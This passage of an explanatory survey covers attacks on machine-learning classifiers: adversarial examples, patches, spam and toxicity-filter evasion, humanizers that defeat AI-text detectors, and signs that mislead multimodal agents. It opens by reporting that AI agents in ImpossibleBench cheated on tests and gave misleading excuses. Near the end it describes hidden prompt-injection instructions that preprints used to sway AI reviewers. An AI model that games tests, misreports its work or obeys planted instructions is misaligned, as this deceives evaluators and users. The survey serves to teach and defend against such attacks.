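Instructions worked less well on complicated tasks in ImpossibleBench. Stricter wording lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% on short problems, but only from 66% to 54% on tasks made from SWE-bench. Giving the model a way to stop and ask for human help cut the rate on those tasks from 54% to 9%, but had far less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Phan and colleagues add that a test with an explicit warning may underestimate how often agents cheat in ordinary use, where people rarely give such a warning.

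Evaluators can also read the transcripts and discount the passes that involved cheating. In ImpossibleBench, judge models detected 86–89% of the cheating on short problems but only 42–65% on tasks made from SWE-bench. One judge accepted Claude Opus 4.1's claim that it had kept a bug to stay compatible with older software. Evaluators can't rely on asking the tested model instead, because the models in AISI's tests described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

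AISI therefore has people review the transcripts behind its published results. NIST also recommends sharing transcripts with outsiders. The SWE-bench leaderboard was already sharing its transcripts when the leak in the project history was discovered, so outsiders could check how much the leak had affected the scores.

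## Computed changes to the input

An attacker can fool a classifier by choosing its input, without changing its training data or tests. A spammer who can read a filter's weights can work out which words to add to a message to get it past the filter. An attacker can do a similar calculation for an image classifier with millions of weights, and the resulting change is often too small for a person to see. The altered image is an adversarial example, an input that the model gets wrong although a person would judge it the same as the original.

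No formula captures what a person would judge as before, so researchers limit the size of the change instead. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the attacker's problem like this:

choose the change δ to maximise L(θ, x + δ, y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here x is the image as a list of pixel values from 0 to 1, y is its correct label and θ is the model's weights. L is the loss, which is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, whereas the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise it. The attacker may change each value by at most ε. A common limit for small photographs is 8/255, or 8 of the 255 steps between the darkest and brightest values. Other versions of the problem limit the length of the change, √Σδᵢ², or the number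 of pixels changed. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer minimises the loss for that answer instead.

### How small changes add up

The problem has an exact solution for a linear classifier, whose score is Σwᵢxᵢ plus a constant. A change δ shifts the score by Σwᵢδᵢ. Each term is largest when the attacker moves that input by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign, so:

largest shift = ε × Σ|wᵢ|

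With 1,000 inputs, an average absolute weight of 0.1 and an ε of 0.05, the shift is 0.05 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 5. Logistic regression turns a score s into a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ), so a shift of 5 can lower the probability of the correct class from 92% to 8%.

Random noise of the same size shifts the score far less, because most of its effects cancel out. If every weight is 0.1 or −0.1 and each of the 1,000 inputs moves up or down by 0.05 at random, the score typically shifts by 0.05 × 0.1 × √1,000, or about 0.16. The calculated change shifts it about 32 times as much, and this advantage grows with the number of inputs.

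*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) demonstrated this on a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing the pixels by 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white, raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The change was large enough to see easily, but people could still read the digits.

### Following the gradient

The first well-known attacks on deep networks were slower. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used a general-purpose optimiser to look for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label. For every image they tried, they found a change that worked and was barely visible. In one set of examples, the network AlexNet labelled every altered photograph an ostrich. On handwritten digits, changes with a standard deviation of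 about 0.06 cut a classifier's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but only cut accuracy to 51%.

Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel value, how fast the loss rises as that value increases. The attacker computes it by backpropagation, as in training, but for the pixels instead of the weights. He then keeps only the sign of each gradient value and moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, adds that he must clip any value outside the valid pixel range.

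With an ε of 0.25, the method made one deep network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, an ε of 0.1 gave an error rate of 87.15%.

One step is exact for a linear classifier, but a deep network's gradient changes as the image moves. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many smaller steps of size α and recalculates the gradient each time:

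xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α × sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

The symbol Π moves any value more than ε from the original back to the limit. The attacker usually starts from a random point within the limit, and may repeat the attack from several starting points and keep the best result. *Auto-ART* (2026), which describes a tool for testing classifiers, uses 100 steps of 2/255 with a limit of 8/255. Four steps in one direction are enough to reach that limit, so the attack uses most of the others to find which values to raise and which to lower.

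A search of this kind could get stuck on a poor solution. To check, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points, but with almost the same loss. They concluded that other gradient-based attacks would be unlikely to do much better, although they could not rule out a rare, much more damaging change that PGD had missed. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard test for defences. The attack also applies to models that take both images and text, since an attacker with the weights can calculate a gradient for the image.

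### Attacks without the weights

In a black-box attack, the attacker can't calculate the gradient but can estimate it by changing one input value at a time and watching the output. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so each estimate would take about 3,000 queries. Many black-box attacks instead try out changes and keep the ones that work.

The best-known example is the one-pixel attack, from *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017). They described each possible change by five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its colour. They started with 400 random candidates. In each round, they made 400 new ones by combining the numbers of existing candidates, and a new candidate replaced an old one if it gave the wrong class a higher probability. The search ran for up to 100 rounds, or about 40,000 queries, for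 each wrong class. Su and colleagues call the attack "semi-black-box" because it needs the model's probabilities as well as its final answer.

The paper's abstract gives a success rate of 68.36% on CIFAR-10 images from Kaggle, but Kaggle's version includes images already blurred, rotated or altered with bad pixels. On the original CIFAR-10 images, in a more restricted test, the attack fooled three networks 22.6%, 35.2% and 31.4% of the time. It succeeded on 16.04% of ImageNet photographs, which are larger than CIFAR-10's 1,024-pixel images, so one pixel is a smaller share of each.

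An attacker can avoid most queries to the target by transfer, computing the change on their own model and then trying it on the target. Szegedy and colleagues tested this by splitting 60,000 handwritten digits into two halves and training networks on each. They made adversarial examples that fooled one network every time, then gave them to a network of the same design trained on the other half.

| Standard deviation of the change | Error of the second network on the adversarial examples | Its error with random noise of about the same size |
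|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 5.9% | 2.4% |
| 0.1 | 43% | 2.7% |

The smallest changes that fooled the first network rarely fooled the second, which was trained on the other half of the data, but the same changes made about 60% larger fooled it almost half the time. Changes transferred much better between networks trained on the same half. The larger changes made for the first network fooled 98% of the time a network that had a different design but was trained on the same half.

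*Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) describes a single faint pattern that, when added to photographs, makes a network misclassify most of them. The same pattern works on several networks.

### A toaster and a stop sign

Changing an image file is easier than changing what a camera records. An attacker who alters a physical object can't control the lighting, the distance or the angle, and very small changes may not show up in a photograph.

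Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, gave up on hiding the change and designed a conspicuous sticker. They chose the patch p as follows:

p = the patch that maximises the average of ln P(toaster | image with p)

The average covers many photographs and random positions, sizes and rotations of the patch, so the result doesn't depend on one scene. When Brown and colleagues photographed a banana on a table, the network VGG16 classified the image as "banana" with 97% confidence. With the printed patch beside the banana, it classified the image as "toaster" with 99% confidence. A picture of a real toaster was much less effective than the patch. Brown and colleagues suggest that a classifier that can give only one label learns to pick the most striking object in view, and that the patch is more striking to the classifier than any real object.

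The researchers had the weights of VGG16. For a black-box test, they designed a patch using four networks and digitally inserted it into images for a fifth. This also worked, but the patch had to be larger. The printed patch had some effect on an outside company's image recognition app, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The classifier had been trained on clean data, unlike the one in the earlier backdoor attack with a Post-it note, so the stickers had to exploit what it had learned from ordinary signs. The researchers optimised the stickers over photographs from different distances and angles, limited them to areas that looked like graffiti, and added a penalty for colours printers can't reproduce.

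The classifier labeled the sign a 45 mph speed limit in all 15 photographs from fixed positions, and in 84.8% of the frames that the researchers sampled from a video filmed from a moving car. But its confidence was often low. In one photograph, it gave the speed limit a probability of 37% and the stop sign 31%. Taking a vote over several frames wouldn't help a car when the classifier mislabels most of them in the same way.

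The test was easier than attacking a real car. Eykholt and colleagues had built the classifier themselves, knew its weights, and cropped each image by hand so that the sign filled it. With more random cropping, the stickers made the classifier read the sign as the intended speed limit 70% of the time. A car's software also needs a detector to find the sign in the whole scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported the more reassuring result stated in its title. Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of their attack did fool detectors.

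### Why such changes exist

Goodfellow and colleagues think that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason as linear classifiers, which is that many small changes can add up. Designers build networks from parts that behave almost linearly because these are easier to train. The success of their one-step attack supports this explanation. So does Szegedy and colleagues' finding that a strong penalty on large weights more than doubled the average change needed to fool a linear classifier, from 0.062 to 0.14, which is consistent with the formula for the largest shift. The penalty also raised the error on ordinary digits from 7.4% to 20%.

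*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation. Many networks are exactly linear within small regions of the input space, with different weights in each region. Under the strict version of the explanation, an image and its adversarial version should lie in the same region. They didn't, and the path between them was less linear than a path in a random direction, which rules out the strict version. But the loss can still rise fairly steadily across many regions, which is enough for the one-step attack to work.

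Another explanation is based on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. Suppose random noise with standard deviation σ on each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values makes a classifier wrong 1% of the time. The length of the noise is about σ × √3,072, or 55σ. But if the boundary between right and wrong answers is roughly flat, it is only 2.3σ from the image, because a normal variable exceeds 2.3 standard deviations 1% of the time. The nearest mistake is therefore about 24 times closer to the image than a typical noisy copy is. This could explain why a classifier that handles noise well still has adversarial examples, but it doesn't explain why a change computed for one network often fools another.

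A third explanation accounts for transfer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that images contain faint patterns that people can't see but that predict the label. A network learns these patterns because they improve its accuracy, and networks with similar training data learn similar ones. An attacker can add the pattern for "cat" to a picture of a dog. Unlike a copyright tag or a hospital's marker, such a pattern would also help on new images from the same source.

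They define a feature f as any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if:

average of y × f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if the average stays above some positive number even when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image:

average of [smallest y × f(x + δ) over the allowed δ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

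Features that meet only the first condition are useful but not robust. Ordinary training has no reason to avoid them.

To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues picked a random target class for each training image, added a small change that made an ordinary network classify the image as that class, and relabelled the image to match. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat", so to a person most of the new training set looked mislabelled. Yet a new network trained on this set did well on ordinary images with correct labels. It could do so only if the changes carried information about real cats and other classes, rather than being meaningless quirks of the first network.

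They also tried to remove the fragile features. For each training image, they adjusted an unrelated image until the two gave nearly the same inputs to the last layer of a robust network. Ordinary training on the adjusted images produced a network with good accuracy and some resistance to attack. When they made the adjusted images with an ordinary network instead of the robust one, training produced a network that was accurate but had almost no resistance. The vulnerability therefore depends on the data as well as on how a network learns.

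The experiments show that such features exist, but there may be other kinds of adversarial example too. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran had built some that didn't use predictive features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and treats them as faults in one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the fragile features are. If they were as useful as ordinary ones, it argues, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone.

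The features may also be less strange than they seem. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. The three explanations can all be partly right. A network may rely on faint patterns because they predict the label, while near-linear behaviour lets an attacker combine the effects of many of them.

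### Training on adversarial examples

The most successful practical defence is to include attacks in the training. Adversarial training looks for the weights that do best against the worst allowed change:

choose θ to minimise the average of [largest L(θ, x + δ, y) over the allowed δ]

For each batch of images, the developer runs an attack on the current network, then trains on the altered images with their correct labels. Ten-step PGD adds ten forward and backward passes per batch, so training takes about 11 times as long.

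Goodfellow and colleagues used their one-step attack in training, which cut the network's error on such attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. Its average confidence when wrong was still 81.4%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error at 86% to 90%. Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD, which protects against stronger attacks. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best network for handwritten digits was over 89% accurate, but their CIFAR-10 network was only 46% accurate. The CIFAR-10 network was 64% accurate against black-box attacks. They also found that a network needs to be considerably larger to resist attacks than to classify ordinary images.

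The protection applies mainly to the kind of change used in training. Brown and colleagues cite work showing that a larger change, or one measured in a different way, could still make such networks misread handwritten digits. Their toaster patch changes part of the image by far more than 8/255.

### Defences that fail a second test

Many other defences seemed to work until somebody attacked them harder. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) cites four papers from 2017 and 2018, including one by Athalye and colleagues, that broke defences other researchers had published.

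A defence can appear to work because it hides the gradient. Suppose a developer rounds every pixel to black or white before classifying an image. A tiny change to a grey pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and gives PGD no direction to follow. A larger change, still within the limit, may push some pixels across the threshold and alter the answer. An attacker who knows about the rounding can leave it out when calculating the gradient, or use a black-box search.

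A builder can therefore get a flattering score by using weak attacks on his own model, much as a researcher can by comparing a new method with a weak rival. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) notes that researchers often measure robustness improperly. It recommends adapting attacks to the defence, using varied attack methods, and checking that each attack has run for long enough. Many researchers now use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, including one that only queries the model. Using a fixed set makes scores comparable, but the set can't adapt to every new defence.

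RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack to rank defended classifiers. *Initial Query*, on the security researcher Nicholas Carlini's website, includes an older copy of the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 table. The top network in that copy had 93.27% accuracy on ordinary images and 71.07% under attack. Its developers had added 50 million synthetic images to the training data, but about a quarter of the images it normally got right still had an adversarial version within the limit of 8/255.

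By June 2026, a network by Bartoldson and colleagues was in first place, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), so the record is presumably above 71.07%. *VanillaBench* (July 2026) counts 98 models in this category and dates the newest to 2024, so progress since then seems to have been slow, or researchers have stopped submitting. Testing also takes a lot of computing time, since each adversarial example requires dozens of passes through the network. To reduce this, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used only a quarter of the test images, which gave accuracies about 0.5% higher than RobustBench's.

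### A guarantee from noise

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee against every small change, including ones that nobody has thought of. The defender adds random noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. Let p_A be the probability of the most common class and p_B that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that no change with an overall length below R can alter the answer:

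R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Its value at 0.9 is 1.28, because a normal variable is less than 1.28 standard deviations above its mean 90% of the time. If σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1, then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

The proof is simplest with two classes. Changing the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. The change does most damage if the boundary between the classes is flat and at right angles to it. In that worst case, the share of copies in the top class falls to:

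Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

This is above one half when the length ‖δ‖ is less than σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A). In the example, a change of length 0.3 lowers the share from 90% to 75% at worst, so the answer stays the same. The proof makes no assumption about the underlying classifier, so the method works with networks of any size.

A radius of 0.64 covers a change of 163 brightness steps to a single value, or of about 5 steps to each of 1,000 values. Spread over all 150,000 or so values in a typical ImageNet photograph, it comes to less than half a step each. Cohen and colleagues measured how many ImageNet photographs their classifiers got right with a guarantee:

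| Radius | Correct and guaranteed | Correct without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows a larger radius but makes ordinary mistakes more common. The guarantee also has a small chance of being wrong, because the defender estimates p_A from a sample. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer and the defender wants 99.9% confidence, she can claim a p_A of at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23 when σ is 0.5. If 100,000 copies all get the same answer, the radius rises only to 1.9. Classifying that many copies of one photograph takes a lot of computing, and a sticker can easily change the image by more than that radius.

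### Whether real attackers compute gradients

Nick Frosst, then a researcher at Google Brain, pointed out that someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can remove the sign. The successes described above all came from researchers, who mostly attacked models they had trained or downloaded. A criminal would often lack the model's weights, and a company can limit or charge for the thousands of queries a black-box search may need.

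Most attackers also have no reason to keep a change invisible. A spammer's message only has to remain readable to a possible customer. Brown and colleagues argue that their patch doesn't need to be hidden either, because many systems run without anyone looking at each input, and a person who noticed the sticker might take it for art. Much of the research on defences assumes that attackers must keep their changes invisible, a restriction that real attackers don't have to observe.

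But only one person has to do the calculation. Brown and colleagues note that somebody could share a finished patch online for others to print, who would not need to know anything about the model or the scene. Developers also publish the weights of many current models, which lets anyone calculate exact gradients for products built on them. Similar searches can find text that gets past a language model's safeguards.

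Gradients are useful to defenders even if no attacker calculates them, because a thorough white-box attack gives a rough upper bound on what a less informed attacker could do under the same limit on the size of the change. But a good score on RobustBench doesn't show that a model can withstand larger changes, such as a sticker on a sign.

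## Simple tricks that defeated learned classifiers

Adding "meeting", "agenda" and "thanks" to a message that says "free prize" lowers the message's score on the five-word spam filter from 3.5 to −0.5, which is enough to reach the inbox. A spammer can guess which words occur in office mail without gradients or the filter's weights. People have beaten much larger systems by common sense or trial and error. Researchers have measured how often some of these tricks succeed, but the only evidence for others is a news report or one person's account.

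### Good words

In *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003) wrote that spammers can get past a filter that scores individual words only by adding good words or using fewer bad ones. Spammers were already trying both, but Graham, a programmer who had helped popularize such filters, reported that his own still caught over 99.7% of his spam.

A spammer can't see which words a filter counts as good. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, describes two attacks on POPFile, a free filter, that he presented in 2004. In the first, he added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. In the second, each message also contained a remote image that showed him when the message had arrived. He used this feedback to train his own filter, and after sending 10,000 messages to one user he had a short list of words that got spam past POPFile.

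An email program that doesn't load remote images stops this attack. The list of words was also of little use against other people's filters. *spam classification breaker*, a post on a mailing list, notes that the words included "Berkshire" and "Marriott", and guesses that Graham-Cumming had once attended a conference there. His filter treated the words as signs of legitimate mail, but the poster's filter did not.

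Many people share the filter of a large email provider, so one list of good words can work on all of them. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), trained two such filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One used naive Bayes and the other logistic regression. They then estimated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through:

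| How the spammer finds the words | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Picks words that are common in ordinary English but rare in spam | 112 words | 149 words |
| Tests words on the filter and takes the first good ones | 59 words (3,083 queries) | 20 words (4,262 queries) |
| Tests words on the filter and looks for the best ones | 29 words (61,982 queries) | 9 words (68,987 queries) |

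Adding random dictionary words to spam backfired, because spam already contained so many of them that they had become a sign of spam. Logistic regression missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes in ordinary use, but it was easier to fool once the spammer could send test messages, because it relied more heavily on a few words. The most effective single word supplied 63% of the reduction in spam score that a typical spam message needed to pass the logistic regression filter, compared with 13% for naive Bayes.

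When a simulated spammer could add up to 100 words to each message, 99.9% of the spam that the logistic regression filter had been blocking got through in the worst case. Lowd and Meek then retrained both filters on examples of the altered spam, and both blocked about as much spam as before the attack. Retraining works only until spammers find new words, so the filter's owner has to retrain faster than spammers can find them.

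A small design choice can also make a filter easier or harder to defeat. Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006) explains that POPFile counted every occurrence of a word in a message, so a spammer could get a message delivered by repeating one good word. SpamBayes and another filter, DSPAM, counted each word once per message.

### Misspelled insults

Graham's other way past a filter, using fewer bad words, works on classifiers that look for abusive comments. Perspective, a service from Google and its sister company Jigsaw, scores how toxic a comment is. Its developers trained it on comments rated by panels of ten people. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (February 2017), Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues took nine insulting phrases from Perspective's demonstration page and misspelled the rude words or broke them up with dots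 or spaces. The scores fell from 79–91% to 2–20%. A single dot inside "stupid" lowered one phrase's score from 86% to 2%.

The system also gave high scores to harmless sentences. "It's stupid and wrong" scored 89%, and "It's not stupid and wrong" still scored 83%. It had apparently learned to react to certain words more than to what a sentence meant, so it missed disguised insults that a reader could still understand.

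Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) retested the same nine altered phrases in *All You Need is "Love"*. Perspective now scored them between 38% and 94%, so its developers had largely fixed the problem. But when Gröndahl and colleagues removed the spaces from the original phrases and added the word "love", all nine scored between 15% and 37%. Perspective labelled anything under 40% as unlikely to be toxic.

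Nine phrases are too few to estimate a success rate, so the same researchers tested seven classifiers from published papers on larger sets of hateful posts. They scored the classifiers by F1, which is 1 if a classifier finds all the hateful posts without flagging any others, and 0 if it finds none. For the five classifiers that process whole words, the "love" trick cut the scores from between 0.36 and 0.79 to 0.01 or less. These classifiers process a sentence without spaces as one unknown word, so "love" is the only word they recognise. The scores of the two that process short sequences of letters fell less, from 0.75 to 0.52 and 0.55, because removing the spaces leaves most of those sequences intact.

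Training on altered examples restored most of the accuracy lost to misspellings, but barely helped the whole-word classifiers when spaces were missing. For the letter-based classifiers, a simpler fix is to delete every space from the training posts and from each new post, so that an attacker's removal of spaces has no effect. This lowered F1 by at most three points.

*All You Need is "Leet"* (Kahu and Ahuja, 2025) also found that Perspective had learned to catch the 2017 misspellings. It reports that its own best alteration still let 86.8% of hateful posts evade detection. Although published in 2025, the paper seems to describe Perspective as it was in about 2019.

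Perspective will not be repaired further. The service will close after December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) discusses what the closure means for researchers who have used its scores as a measurement tool.

Many platforms now use large language models as moderators, which should handle misspelled insults better than classifiers that count words. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of these models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It started with 5,002 posts that moderation on Chinese platforms had missed until users reported them. Another language model rewrote the posts using tricks that real users had tried, and revised its approach based on which versions the moderator blocked. After twelve rounds, an average of 80.3% of the rewritten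 posts got past the moderator and were still recognisably harmful, ranging from 73.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 88.8% for GLM 5.1.

That average doesn't measure the share of harmful posts that these models would miss in service, because all the original posts had already fooled a moderation system and a platform might block an account that kept resubmitting the same message. Jian and colleagues also didn't measure how often the moderators flag harmless posts. But their result makes it unlikely that a newer model alone solves the problem. Fine-tuning three smaller models on real moderation data didn't solve it either. It lowered the attack's success rate from 92.2% to 89.1% for one and raised it slightly for the other two.

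### Rewriting machine-written text

Detectors of AI-written text learn to recognise the style of language models, and the best ones can be very accurate on unaltered text. *Synthetic Sources* (2026) tested two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 200 texts written by people and 200 by recent models. Both classified all 400 correctly. Zero errors in 200 texts of each kind means that the true error rate on similar texts is probably below 1.5%.

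Paraphrasing removes some of the style that detectors rely on. Companies now sell "humanizers", programs that rewrite AI text so that detectors classify it as human. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested one called Undetectable AI, using the abstracts of 642 academic papers. They had Gemini 3 Flash produce three versions of each abstract, ranging from a rewrite of the original to a new abstract based only on the article. For papers from 2023 to 2025, the detector Pangram missed 13.5% of these versions and the detector GPTZero missed 38.4%. After the humanizer rewrote them, Pangram missed 96.6% and GPTZero missed 96.1%.

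Neither detector flagged any of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015, before chatbots were available. But Pangram flagged 80% of the recent abstracts that Gemini was only asked to improve, and GPTZero flagged 49%. An author who asks a model to polish her own abstract may therefore be more likely to be accused than one who has a model write the whole abstract and then runs it through a humanizer. Karr and colleagues note that their prompt asked Gemini to rewrite the abstracts rather than correct their grammar, so lighter editing may be safer.

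Humanizers vary widely in how well they evade detectors. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) examined the output of 11 commercial tools in the October 2026 round of a public ranking. Seven commercial detectors had estimated the probability that a person wrote each text. The averages ranged from 0.96 for the most successful tool to 0.13 for Undetectable AI, the least successful. The two studies used different texts and detectors, and perhaps different settings. Detector companies may also have trained on the tool's output in the meantime, as spam filters do with new spam.

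Rewriting a text with these tools can also change its details, which a detector's score doesn't measure. Twenty of the ranking's source texts contained at least one number, name or quoted phrase that a program could check. Each of the 11 tools changed or dropped such a detail in 35% to 65% of these texts. Most of the changes were to quoted phrases, many of which were only sample wording. Counting only numbers and names, ten of the tools still altered at least one in 20% or more of the texts that contained any. A student who uses a humanizer to hide her source may therefore hand in false figures.

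In a second check, Wang and colleagues asked Jev, a general model that returns a probability for each possible answer, whether a person or an AI had written passages from US federal agencies and versions of them that an open humanizer had rewritten. Jev's AUC was 0.864, compared with 0.65 to 0.69 for four specialised detectors. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the human passages, Jev caught 57% of the humanized ones. At the obvious threshold of 0.5, it wrongly flagged 24% of the human passages, which is far too many for accusing anyone of cheating.

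### Rotated photographs, written labels and a cardboard box

Image classifiers also fail after changes that anyone could make. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotated photographs by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about a tenth of their width. With the worst combination for each photograph, accuracy fell from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet. A random rotation does much less harm, so an attacker has to try many and check the result of each. The researchers raised worst-case accuracy to 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet by training on difficult rotations and taking a vote over several rotated copies of each image.

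CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, learned to match pictures with captions from the web. Many of those pictures contain writing, so it also learned to read. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) showed CLIP a green apple, which it identified correctly with 85.6% confidence. When they stuck a handwritten label saying "iPod" on the apple, CLIP identified it as an iPod with 99.7% confidence. This trick, called a typographic attack, requires only a handwritten label, whereas the toaster patch had to be computed.

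Newer models that take both images and text can describe an apple with a label on it, but they can also follow written instructions, which gives attackers another way to mislead them. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) put misleading signs in front of such models while the models controlled simulated drones and cars and a small real vehicle, and the signs could change what the vehicles did. The researchers used a program to search for effective wording, so their success rates don't measure how well an improvised sign would work.

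In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre, a former soldier who writes about military technology, describes a US military test of a system for detecting people. Engineers had spent several days training it on marines walking around. Eight marines then had to approach it from a distance and touch it without being detected. Two somersaulted all the way, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree. According to Scharre, the system detected none of the eight.

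The system had probably learned what walking marines look like, and a moving box doesn't look like one. A guard or a simple motion sensor would presumably have noticed a box crossing a field. But this was one test of an experimental system, and Scharre heard about it from an official involved in the project. There is no published success rate or public account of whether the engineers fixed the problem.

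### Faces that look old enough

Age-estimation systems predict a person's age from a picture of their face. In July 2025, when British law began to require age checks for some online content, news sites reported that people had passed the check on the chat service Discord by showing it a character from the video game *Death Stranding*. Later reports described children who had passed other checks with drawn-on facial hair.

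A realistic game character has the features of an adult face, so a program that only estimates age may judge the picture correctly even when a child is holding the phone. Companies therefore add a separate test for whether a live person is in front of the camera. This test can catch a game character but not a drawn-on moustache, because the child is really there. Checking an identity document as well would catch both tricks, but it would reduce privacy. These reports are anecdotes, so they show that somebody got through but not how many others tried the same thing and failed.

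### Harmless text in a harmful file

In July 2019, the security company Skylight Cyber reported a good-word attack on Cylance's antivirus product, which used machine learning to judge whether a file was malicious. The researchers had noticed that the product strongly favoured files resembling a popular game. When they added text from the game to 384 malicious files, the product accepted close to 90% of them, although the files were just as harmful as before. The test covered only the machine learning product, so a company's other defences might still have stopped the files. Cylance soon released a fix that closed this gap.

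Skylight found the trick after studying how the product worked. It was as simple as adding "meeting" to a spam message, and it worked for the same reason.

### A losing strategy that beat a Go champion

KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any person, relies on a network that estimates who is winning, though it isn't itself a classifier. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes another program trained to find KataGo's weaknesses. The attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength, even though human amateurs could easily beat the attacker. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring. KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late.

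Although a computer found this strategy, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned it and won 14 of 15 games without help from a computer during play. KataGo had played millions of games against itself, but such rings presumably seldom mattered in those games, so its great strength in ordinary positions did not protect it in this one.

The developers then trained KataGo on positions from the attack. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested this defence and two others. The defences helped against the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all of them, winning 91% of games against the version of KataGo trained on the attack positions. This failure is more worrying than a similar one in spam filtering, because Go has fixed rules and a clear result, while people disagree about whether some emails are spam.

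### Notes to the reviewer

Some academics now ask a language model to help them review papers, which gives authors a reason to write for the model. In July 2025, *Nikkei Asia* reported finding hidden instructions in 17 preprints from 14 institutions. The instructions, in white or tiny letters, told AI reviewers to give a favourable review. A human reader would not notice them, but a program that extracts the text from the file passes them to the model with the rest.

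The language model has learned to follow instructions and can't always distinguish its user's instructions from those in the document. *Nikkei Asia* counted attempts to influence reviews this way but didn't establish that any paper got a better review as a result. One author defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who used AI against a conference's rules. Organisers can find invisible text by comparing the text extracted from the file with what appears on the page. This check wouldn't catch persuasive sentences in plain sight, which a human reviewer might take for ordinary boasting.

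### What the tricks have in common

Most of these attacks use one of Graham's two ways past a spam filter. The word "love", the iPod label, the text from a game, the drawn-on moustache and the note to the reviewer all add evidence for the answer the attacker wants. The misspellings, the humanizers and the cardboard box remove evidence for the answer he doesn't want. In each case, the system had learned to rely on something that usually goes with the right answer, as a network may rely on a hospital's marker. The attacker could change that thing without changing the right answer. The rotated photographs and the ring of stones instead gave the system a kind of input that was rare in its training.

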